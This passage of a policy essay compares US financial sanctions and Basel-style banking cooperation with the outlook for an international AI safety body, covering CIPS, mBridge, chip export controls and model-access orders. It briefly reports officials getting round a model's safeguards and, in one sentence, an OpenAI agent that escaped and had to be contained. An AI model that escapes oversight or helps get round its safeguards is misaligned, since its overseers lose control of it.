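Another objection is that sanctions weaken the network they depend on. President Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman also warn that states will look for other networks if the United States uses its position too often. They think American allies would be the most dangerous to lose, because European countries control important hubs or could build rival ones.

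China has built the most important alternative. Its central bank launched the Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in October 2015 to settle payments in yuan. Unlike SWIFT, CIPS can both carry payment instructions and settle the payments. A payment between two CIPS members therefore does not have to pass through an American bank, as Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip* points out. Project mBridge, an experimental network for central banks' digital currencies, has a similar purpose.

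CIPS has grown quickly but unevenly. It handled 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion, in the first ten months of 2026, according to Bloomberg's calculations, reported in Báo Mới's *Giao dịch nhân dân tệ qua hệ thống thanh toán* (2026). That was more than in all of 2025, when growth slowed to 3 per cent from 43 per cent in 2024. On its busiest day, in April 2026, CIPS handled about $183 billion. CHIPS averaged about twelve times that amount per day in early 2026, and Fedwire handles more than CHIPS.

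Almost nine in ten CIPS participants still depend on SWIFT, the network they might want to avoid. At the end of August 2026, CIPS had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). Only direct participants can make CIPS payments by themselves. Indirect participants have to send their instructions to a direct one through SWIFT, the French bank Natixis explains in etnet's *【聚焦人幣】法國外貿銀行：無論伊朗局勢或制裁情況如何，人民幣跨境支付系統都將強勁增長* (2026).

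Payments through CIPS rose by 63 per cent between February and March 2026, after fighting broke out in Iran, and some observers suspected sanctions evasion. Natixis disagreed because yuan payments also rose through SWIFT, which excludes sanctioned institutions. This does not rule out evasion, since a front company can use an ordinary bank. However, the rise was measured against a February shortened by the Chinese new year holiday. Natixis explained the longer trend more convincingly by pointing to China's own cross-border payments, of which a record 56 per cent were now in yuan.

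Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, told Bloomberg that CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, matters mainly because it is ready if banks need to switch, so the number of members may matter more than the value of payments. This is the strongest case for taking CIPS seriously, because China needs to be able to keep buying oil and selling machinery if the United States cuts off its banks, and that doesn't require the yuan to replace the dollar. Since February 2026, new rules have made it easier for foreign banks to become direct participants.

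CIPS offers less protection against secondary sanctions. It can route a payment around American banks, so that they can neither see nor freeze it. But Chinese banks had CIPS in 2024 and still turned away Russian customers, because they were afraid of losing the dollar accounts they needed for business with everyone else. A bank is safe from that threat only if it can do without dollars, as the Bank of Kunlun could to some extent. After the Treasury cut it off, it continued to handle payments with Iran because it had little American business left to lose.

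The yuan is still a minor currency in payments between countries. In August 2026 it ranked fifth on SWIFT, with 3.26 per cent of recorded payments (EconoTimes, *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure*, 2026). The dollar's share was 50.49 per cent in December 2025 (News, *US dollars share of global reserves shrinks amid policy uncertainty*, 2026). Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, put the yuan's share at 6 to 7 per cent when he included CIPS and payments inside banks (Ding, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, 2026). SWIFT's data miss some yuan payments, so the true share is probably higher than 3.26 per cent, though Pan has an interest in a generous estimate.

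The dollar's share of central banks' foreign currency reserves was falling long before the current disputes began. It was 71.19 per cent at the beginning of 1999 and about 59 per cent at the end of 2021, just before Russia's reserves were frozen. By the end of June 2026 it was 56.70 per cent, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?* (2026). The share fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the freeze, so the freeze did not clearly speed up the decline. In the second quarter of 2026 central banks' dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion, and the dollar's share fell because the banks added nearly $100 billion in euros.

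The yuan has not benefited, and its share of reserves was lower in June 2026, at 2.11 per cent, than at the end of 2021. A central bank that fears an American freeze has little reason to prefer an asset that Beijing could freeze, and China also restricts how much money people can move out of the country. Many central banks have instead chosen gold, which nobody abroad can freeze if a country keeps it in its own vaults. The reserve figures exclude gold, but central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of it in each of the three years from 2022, about twice the average of the previous decade.

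The dollar's share of reserves may also be a poorer measure of exposure to US sanctions than it once was. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), governments have moved dollars from their reserves to state banks and pension funds. China's state banks now hold almost as much in foreign assets as its central bank does. Dollars moved this way do not appear in the reserve figures, but the United States could freeze many of them just as easily.

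The dollar was on one side of 89.2 per cent of all currency trades in April 2025, slightly more than when Simmons wrote in 2001. The overuse objection is therefore true mainly of countries that are already under sanctions. A Russian official has said that the dollar and the euro made up only 15 per cent of Russia's international settlements by the end of 2025, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до максимума с 2014 года* (2026). Most other countries have taken some precautions but continue to use dollars. This could change if the United States imposed sanctions on large allies or tried to cut off a major Chinese bank from dollar clearing.

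### Is finance above geopolitics?

Eurasia Group's account of finance is wrong about payments. The United States has used dollar clearing to enforce its foreign policy for decades, against friends as well as enemies, and the European Union has used its own financial hubs when it agreed with the aim.

The related claim from Bremmer's companies, that cooperation lasts because every major power fears a financial collapse, is better supported. In 2012 the Treasury punished the Bank of Kunlun, a small bank owned by China's state oil company. Cutting off one of China's largest banks would have risked a panic that also hurt American banks and companies. In 2022 Europe spared the Russian bank it needed to pay for gas. Fear of the consequences seems to restrain governments, but it leaves them plenty of room for coercion on a smaller scale.

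Some of the institutions that cooperate on technical rules also take part in coercion. The Federal Reserve, which helps to write the Basel rules, imposed $508 million of BNP Paribas's penalty. The FATF, which Christina Parajon Skinner included among her models for AI governance, requires banks to send the names of payers and payees along with a payment. This helps police trace criminals' money, but it also gives sanctions officials the names they search for. Technical standards can thus make a chokepoint more effective even when the people who write them don't intend this. If countries agreed on a common format for reporting dangerous AI models, a government could use the reports to choose targets for sanctions as well as to prevent accidents.

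Such suspicions did not stop cooperation in Basel. China put its version of Basel III into force less than six months after the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, and its regulator was still correcting those rules in response to foreign reviewers the following summer. Chinese supervisors could hardly have believed that finance as a whole was free of politics, but to cooperate they only had to believe that the Committee's work was useful to them and that the United States was not using it as a weapon.

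This narrows the first premise of the argument against a Basel for AI. Banking cooperation depended at most on keeping one activity out of politics, within a field where governments also coerced one another, since nobody had managed to insulate the whole field. The Bank of Kunlun was a small case, however, and relations between Washington and Beijing were much better in 2012. Freezing Russia's reserves and suspending Russia from some financial bodies strained that separation far more.

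## Whether financial standard-setting stayed insulated from sanctions

In 2013 Chinese supervisors were correcting their bank capital rules for foreign reviewers while the US Treasury was punishing a Chinese bank. This is an example of compartmentalization, in which states continue technical work together while coercing each other in the same field. Technocratic insulation is a separate matter of whether specialists or politicians make the decisions. Politicians can fight over a capital rule for years without linking it to a foreign dispute, or leave specialists alone for years and then suddenly exclude those from a rival country.

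Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put compartmentalization under much more strain than the small Chinese case had.

### Russia's suspensions

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) suspended the Russian central bank from all its services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson said the BIS was following international sanctions where they applied and would not help anyone get round them, according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022).

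This decision also excluded Russia from the Basel Committee's meetings, because the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts them, so the Committee did not have to expel Russia. The BIS's *Organisation and governance* still lists Russia among the Committee's 28 member jurisdictions, with a note about the suspension.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which also works from the BIS in Basel, describes Russia's absence in milder terms. Russian authorities "have agreed not to participate in FSB meetings at present", according to its *Members of the FSB*, which still lists a Russian deputy finance minister. It is unclear how freely the Russians agreed, since several of the most powerful members had just frozen the Russian central bank's reserves.

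Many financial committees depend on the BIS, so it could shut Russia out of several of them at once. The World Association of Nuclear Operators could instead keep both Russia and Ukraine by moving Ukraine's plants to another regional centre. Designers of an AI body meant to survive a war between members might prefer a similar regional structure.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, acted more slowly but more formally. During 2022 it barred Russia from leadership roles and then from its project teams. On 24 February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any country, according to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023). The FATF (2023) cited attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, reports of arms trade with countries under United Nations sanctions, and cyber attacks from Russia. It did not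 claim that Russia's anti-money-laundering rules had worsened, and its own reviewers had judged them fairly favourably in 2019.

According to Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war*, Russia can no longer attend FATF meetings or see FATF documents, but it still has to apply the standards and pay its dues. It also kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that does the same work and includes China and India.

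Ukraine wanted the FATF to put Russia on its blacklist as well, which would have warned banks everywhere against doing business with Russia. The FATF had not done so by its October 2024 meeting, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. So its members were more willing to exclude Russia from meetings than to change its technical rating for political reasons. They may have wanted to protect the credibility of the ratings, or China or India may have objected, since the FATF normally decides by consensus.

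Exclusion also weakens a country's reasons to follow the rules. Law360's *Isolated Russian Banks Reconsidering Basel Rulebook* reports that Andrei Kostin, the head of the Russian state bank VTB, asked a meeting of Russian bankers, "Why do we need Basel?" He complained that the Basel rules made US Treasury bonds the logical purchase for VTB, which could not use them. Kostin does not write Russia's banking rules, and most bankers would like lighter ones. Still, Peter Knaack found that Chinese banks gained credibility abroad by following Basel III, and such credibility is of little use to a bank that sanctions have shut out of most foreign markets.

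### The mBridge project

China faced a different test in Project mBridge, an effort to build a shared payment platform on which central banks issue digital versions of their currencies and commercial banks use them to pay one another directly. If an importer in Bangkok owed a supplier in Shenzhen 1 million yuan, the importer's bank could exchange digital baht for digital yuan on the platform and immediately transfer the yuan to the supplier's bank. Computers run by the participating central banks would check the transaction. No bank in New York would take part, so none could block the payment.

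The BIS began the project in 2021 with the central banks of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Commercial banks tried it with real money in 2022. By mid-2024 the partners had a basic working version, and Saudi Arabia's central bank had joined. The BIS lists 31 observers, including the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the innovation centre of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The BIS therefore helped China develop a way to pay without American banks for more than two years after Western governments froze Russia's reserves, with part of the Federal Reserve System as an observer.

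On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, the general manager of the BIS, announced that it was leaving Project mBridge. He said it was leaving because the partners could "carry it on by themselves", not because of failure or "political considerations", according to Zawya's *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge*. His explanation is less convincing because he said in the same remarks that mBridge was many years from being ready to operate. However, the BIS department that ran the project exists to start experiments rather than to operate payment systems, so it would have had to leave at some point.

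Many people suspected that the BIS had another reason for leaving mBridge. A week earlier, President Vladimir Putin had hosted a summit in Kazan of the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China. *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that the BIS left after Putin had identified the technology behind mBridge as a way to get round sanctions. Carstens insisted that mBridge was not a "BRICS bridge". But *US dollar system needs digital payments to counter BRICS, other challenges* (Gallucci, 2024) quotes him telling another meeting in late October that the BIS could not support a BRICS project "because we cannot operate with countries that are subject to sanctions".

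Both explanations may be partly true. The partners' progress made it possible for the BIS to leave, and Putin's interest probably explains why it left when it did. The BIS has not published its internal discussions, so this is an inference from the timing and from what Carstens said.

Russia had never been a partner in mBridge. If the suspicion is right, the BIS stopped working with China because of what Russia might do with the platform. AI testers could face the same problem, since a method that the United States was willing to share with China might reach other countries.

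The remaining partners kept the mBridge platform, whose main technology China had supplied. By December 2024, MNI's *China-led mBridge To Expand In Asia, EM Markets* described plans for more members in Asia and other emerging markets. The BIS's departure therefore left China with the system and removed an outside partner that might have pressed for checks against sanctions evasion.

### China's place in Basel since 2022

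China has kept its place on both the Basel Committee, to which its central bank and banking regulator belong, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where it has three seats. The FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Standards Implementation* lists both Pan Gongsheng, China's central bank governor, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as members of the committee that monitors whether countries apply agreed standards.

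In 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Carrie Lam, the chief executive of Hong Kong, which has its own banking rules but is under Chinese sovereignty. She later said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. Yet Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, an official from the same government, co-leads the Basel Committee's standard-setting group with a British regulator. The group drafts rules that American regulators are supposed to apply.

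The Committee has also continued to set standards. In October 2026 it adopted measures against "window-dressing", in which a very large bank temporarily shrinks before a reporting date to look less important and need less capital (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). The measures matter to China because five of its banks are on the FSB's list of 29 banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. One of them, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, must hold extra capital worth 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the same as Bank of America (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, 2026).

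The seats and lists show that neither side has ended the work on financial standards, though not how much Chinese officials contribute or how frankly they speak. The coercion has continued all the same. The United States threatened Chinese banks over trade with Russia in December 2023. In July 2025 the European Union banned dealings with two small Chinese banks for the same reason, and China retaliated the next month against two banks in Lithuania.

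### The American dispute over Basel III

Since 2022, the largest gap in adoption of the Basel rules has come from American domestic politics. The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017, but the United States had still not adopted it by early December 2026.

In 2023 American regulators, led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed rules that would have raised some banks' capital requirements by as much as 20 per cent. The banks campaigned against the plan, won over many members of Congress and divided the regulators (Schroeder 2026, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*). The dispute lasted until Donald Trump returned to office and his administration sided with the banks. In March 2026 the regulators proposed cutting the largest banks' requirements by 4.8 per cent from existing levels.

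The Federal Reserve's board approved the new proposal six to one. Barr, who had stayed on the board, voted against it and called the changes "unnecessary and unwise". Democrats usually want stricter rules so that taxpayers do not have to rescue banks, while Republicans worry more about lending and growth. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), most bank executives wanted a quick, bipartisan vote because that would make the rules harder for a later Democratic administration to reverse.

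The banks also disagreed with one another. According to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026), JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to a change in the extra charge for very large banks, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. Banks also disagreed about credit cards. The proposal would make them hold capital against 10 per cent of the credit that customers could use but had not. A bank with $10 billion of unused card limits would have to treat $1 billion as already lent. Banks can now ignore unused limits because they may cancel them at any time, but regulators doubt that all banks would do so in a crisis.

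On 1 December 2026 Bowman told a House of Representatives committee that she expected the final rules before the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). A lawsuit accuses her of meeting the heads of large banks in secret to shape the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are not final, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026).

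These arguments are about mortgages, credit cards, bailouts and which American banks should pay more. China had applied the last part of Basel III since January 2024, so American politicians could have used the rivalry to argue for either matching China's rules or undercutting them, but the two sides were not divided over the rivalry. Ortino's simpler explanation for such delays is that Basel standards have no legal force, so a government can depart from them without a formal penalty, and domestic interests can easily prevail over an international promise.

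The delay has affected other countries too. Britain postponed its own version to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. Competition between allies hurt the Basel standard here, as it had in the 1980s.

The dispute shows that a subject can be thoroughly political at home and still stay out of a conflict with a foreign rival. American officials kept meeting Chinese officials in Basel even though they were not insulated from Congress or the banks. But a member has still not applied the agreement after nine years, so it is not much of a success for technical cooperation.

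### Capital rules and the means of coercion

By the end of 2026 Russia and China stood in very different positions:

| Body or project | Its work | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Bank capital and supervision | On the list, but cannot attend | Two seats |
| FSB | Risks to the whole financial system | On the list, but does not attend | Three seats |
| FATF | Rules against money laundering | Suspended in 2023 | Member |
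| mBridge | A working payment platform | Never a partner | Still a partner, but the BIS left in 2024 |

Basel and mBridge are a useful comparison because China took part in both during the same years, under the same host. The best explanation for their different outcomes is that a new payment system can weaken the US's ability to enforce sanctions, while bank capital rules don't affect it. The US Treasury can cut off a Chinese bank just as easily whatever capital China requires its banks to hold. If large Chinese, Thai and Gulf banks could pay one another through mBridge, American banks would see fewer payments and could freeze fewer of them, though secondary sanctions would remain a threat.

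The BIS also hosts the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which sets standards for payment systems. The Bank for International Settlements' *CPMI* lists the People's Bank of China among the committee's members. So central banks could still discuss payments with China, even though the BIS had stopped helping to build a payment route that could escape American control.

Inertia is another possible explanation. The Basel Committee is fifty years old, and excluding China would mean taking away a seat it already has. The BIS could leave mBridge, a three-year-old experiment, without taking a seat from anyone. Inertia probably helped to protect the Committee's work, though two cases cannot show how much. But it does not explain why the BIS left mBridge just after Putin praised it.

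The explanation based on coercion does not fit Russia's case. Bank capital rules are no more useful to the Russian army than to the Chinese one, yet Russia lost access to the Basel Committee within two weeks of the invasion. While relations are merely bad, what rivals can do together seems to depend on the subject of the work. Once one of them starts a large war, its opponents may exclude it even from harmless work.

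### Whether China has been tested

A sceptic can therefore say that China has kept its place only because it has not yet done what Russia did. Russia's history supports this reading. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted lending to its largest state banks, and the other members of the Group of Eight stopped meeting it. Russia nevertheless stayed in the Basel Committee, which rated its capital rules compliant in 2016. By 2021 banking rules had been kept separate from the dispute for seven years, but an observer who expected this to continue would have been wrong within a year.

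China's position now resembles Russia's between 2014 and 2022, with sanctions on some of its banks and companies but no general break. The most likely cause of such a break would be a Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan.

Excluding China would be much riskier for the other members, however. No Russian bank has been on the FSB's list of systemically important banks, so the other members could lose contact with Russian supervisors without losing information about a bank that might bring down their own. If one of the five Chinese banks on the list got into trouble, American and European supervisors would urgently need to talk to the officials in Beijing who knew its condition. Western governments might therefore tolerate more from China than they did from Russia before shutting it out. But they might not consider the risks so calmly during a war, and China might leave first.

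The separation of financial standard-setting from politics has so far survived years of hostility between Washington and Beijing, but it might not survive a war. An AI body like the Basel Committee could likewise keep Chinese and American testers in contact through years of ordinary rivalry, then lose one side in a crisis over Taiwan, when both governments would be most tempted to use AI models that nobody had tested properly.

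## Chips and model access as instruments of coercion

Bank supervisors could keep meeting through years of sanctions because capital rules do not affect the US Treasury's power over dollar payments. AI testers would be in a more awkward position because they have to use or examine the same things Washington limits access to in order to coerce Chinese AI companies, namely chips, computing power and, briefly in 2026, American models.

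### Who controls the supply of computing power

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train advanced models, but it owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto silicon with light (lithography), etches and coats the silicon, and repeats the cycle many times. Another plant joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. A data centre then connects thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling.

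| Step | Main suppliers | Direct jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
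| Data centres | Many owners | Wherever each one stands |

American jurisdiction extends further than the table shows. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which almost every advanced chip factory needs. In 2020 it used the rule to make TSMC stop producing chips for the Chinese company Huawei. To keep ASML's best machines out of China, it has relied on the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship one there.

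This fits Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence fairly well. The supply chain has a few hubs, and the United States has legal power over most of them and an agency to use it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The chip supply chain differs from SWIFT, which banks use because other banks do. Chipmakers use ASML because its machines are very hard to build, so China could escape this chokepoint without persuading anyone else to switch if its engineers built an equally good machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had a prototype, which had not yet produced working chips.

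Control over chips also doesn't last as long as control over payments. A bank needs New York's cooperation for every dollar payment, but a chip keeps working for years after its sale, whoever has it. American officials have spent much of the time since 2022 trying to control what happens to chips after export.

### From a ban to licensed sales

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the administration restricted those too. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 the bureau added controls on fast memory and extended its authority over foreign-made equipment.

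President Joe Biden's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

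In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A laboratory independent of the seller had to check every shipment, and buyers had to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

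A government that takes a share of the revenue from chip sales is treating chips partly as an ordinary export, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China's access to them endangers the nation. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip, in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering it. Neither government had decided whether it cared more about trade or about dependence.

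### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies had meanwhile found another way to use American chips, without bringing them into China. As exports to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, who sent their data over the internet and received the results.

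In mid-November 2026 the United States moved to restrict this business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries under American arms embargoes. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese. The bureau decides applications case by case.

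The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips these companies use at one data centre or a group of linked ones. A chip's score is the number of trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

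DeepSeek reported training V3, its main model of late 2024, in less than two months on 2,048 chips of about the same computing power. With 750 such chips, training would take about five months. So the threshold would not stop a Chinese company from training a model of that generation, but it would badly slow one that relied on rented chips to match the best models of 2026, which take far more computing power to train.

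The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. Suppose a company in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese video game developer. The chips would not move, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the bureau treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Companies that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence from 19 November, when the rule took effect. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

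Washington also learns more about who uses the chips. Exporters must investigate a data centre's customers, and if the data centre cannot supply enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. American companies there are exempt, but their suppliers must send the bureau monthly reports. This monitoring resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, though officials rely on companies to report honestly.

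Like secondary sanctions, the rule puts pressure on third countries. The bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. But the bureau's legal position is weaker than the Treasury's over dollar clearing. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, and it supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. It now claims that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, but a court might disagree.

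The export specialists at the Bureau of Industry and Security did not write the rule alone, and may not have written any of it. In an unusual press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. The decision fits well with the second premise of the argument against a Basel for AI, that technocratic insulation fails once a subject becomes a security matter.

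### Partners under pressure

The United States needs other governments because many of the hubs are outside its territory. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of minerals, chips and AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which they called protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour. They also planned working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because Trump ordered the government to use that name, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

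The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which have jurisdiction over the two tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain, did not sign. Signing the declaration did not protect countries from American controls. The new rule classed Singapore as one of the five countries with a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also required licences for chips going to the Emirates and made it harder for Israeli chip designers to get their chips made.

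Chinese officials saw Pax Silica as a bloc against China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it an "exclusive small circle". When Pax Silica launched, the State Department had said it was not meant to isolate any country, according to the American government broadcaster VOA (2026). But a working group on AI security without China could easily become a rival to any common body that included China.

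### Cutting off access to models

A company that runs its models on its own computers can cut off a user at any time, so access to a model is a better chokepoint than a chip. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic said in a post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

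Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone could get Fable 5 to find flaws in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company replied that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the weakness, but the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

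The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was aimed at more than China and, read literally, would have stopped the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute from testing the models, although Britain is one of America's closest allies. The Basel Committee's reviewers never faced a comparable risk of losing access, because the rules they reviewed were public.

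The order remained an exception. The November rule removed Biden's general control on model weights, so Washington had no standing licensing system for models and would have to act case by case. Washington also could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, which limits this kind of coercion to models that companies keep on their own machines.

American companies and politicians also accuse Chinese developers of copying models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can transfer some of the first model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee on China said that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold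 more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic has detailed records of its own traffic, but it also competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls. Distillation probably explains only part of their progress, since they have also published original methods. The accusations still matter for cooperation on safety, because safety testing, like distillation, involves sending a model large numbers of questions. An American company that gave a Chinese institute enough access to test a model thoroughly would want assurance that nobody was saving the answers to train another model.

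### China's chokepoint

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Shortages soon reached carmakers, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week.

In October 2025 China went further with a rule much like the American one on foreign products. Companies outside China would have needed its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. China planned to review applications involving advanced chips, or AI with potential military uses, case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that month, China suspended the October measures for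 a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

So coercion over AI goes both ways, which is hardly true of coercion over dollars. The truce also resembles the restraint governments have shown in finance, since both sides drew back when the harm became large. But fear of retaliation did not prevent the American rule of November 2026. China's Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

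### How export controls reached standards meetings

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to export to. The listing was meant to limit Huawei's access to American technology, but it also disrupted the committees that write technical standards for mobile networks and other equipment.

Export law treats explaining technology to a foreigner as an export. An American engineer who described an unpublished design to a standards committee with Huawei members might therefore have broken the law. Published information was exempt, but lawyers could not be sure whether a members' meeting counted as publication. Some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so a measure against Huawei gave Huawei more influence over standards that American companies would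 later have to follow.

The Commerce Department corrected this in June 2020 with a rule that let companies developing standards share some less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence. In 2022 it extended the exemption to other organisations on the list. Cautious lawyers had reduced technical cooperation with China without anyone having decided to end it, as NASA staff did when they turned Chinese astronomers away in 2013. Officials could fix the problem once they saw that it hurt American companies.

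AI safety work could easily have the same trouble. In 2025 the United States added Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List. Z.ai's model later helped to contain OpenAI's escaped agent, and the Academy had hosted one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The standards exemption applies to work meant to produce a published standard. It would probably cover a common definition of an AI incident, but a private exchange of testing methods would be harder to qualify.

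### Do controls help or hurt safety talks?

Opponents of the controls say that China will not openly discuss shared dangers with a government that is trying to hold back its industry. China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could also suspect that an American proposal to limit dangerous training was a disguised export control.

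There is some evidence of this suspicion. In 2025 members of Congress proposed making chips report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. That July, China's internet regulator cited such proposals when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. The same technology could help two countries verify an agreement on how much computing power each may use, but it will be harder to propose for that purpose once China sees it as a tool for enforcing American controls.

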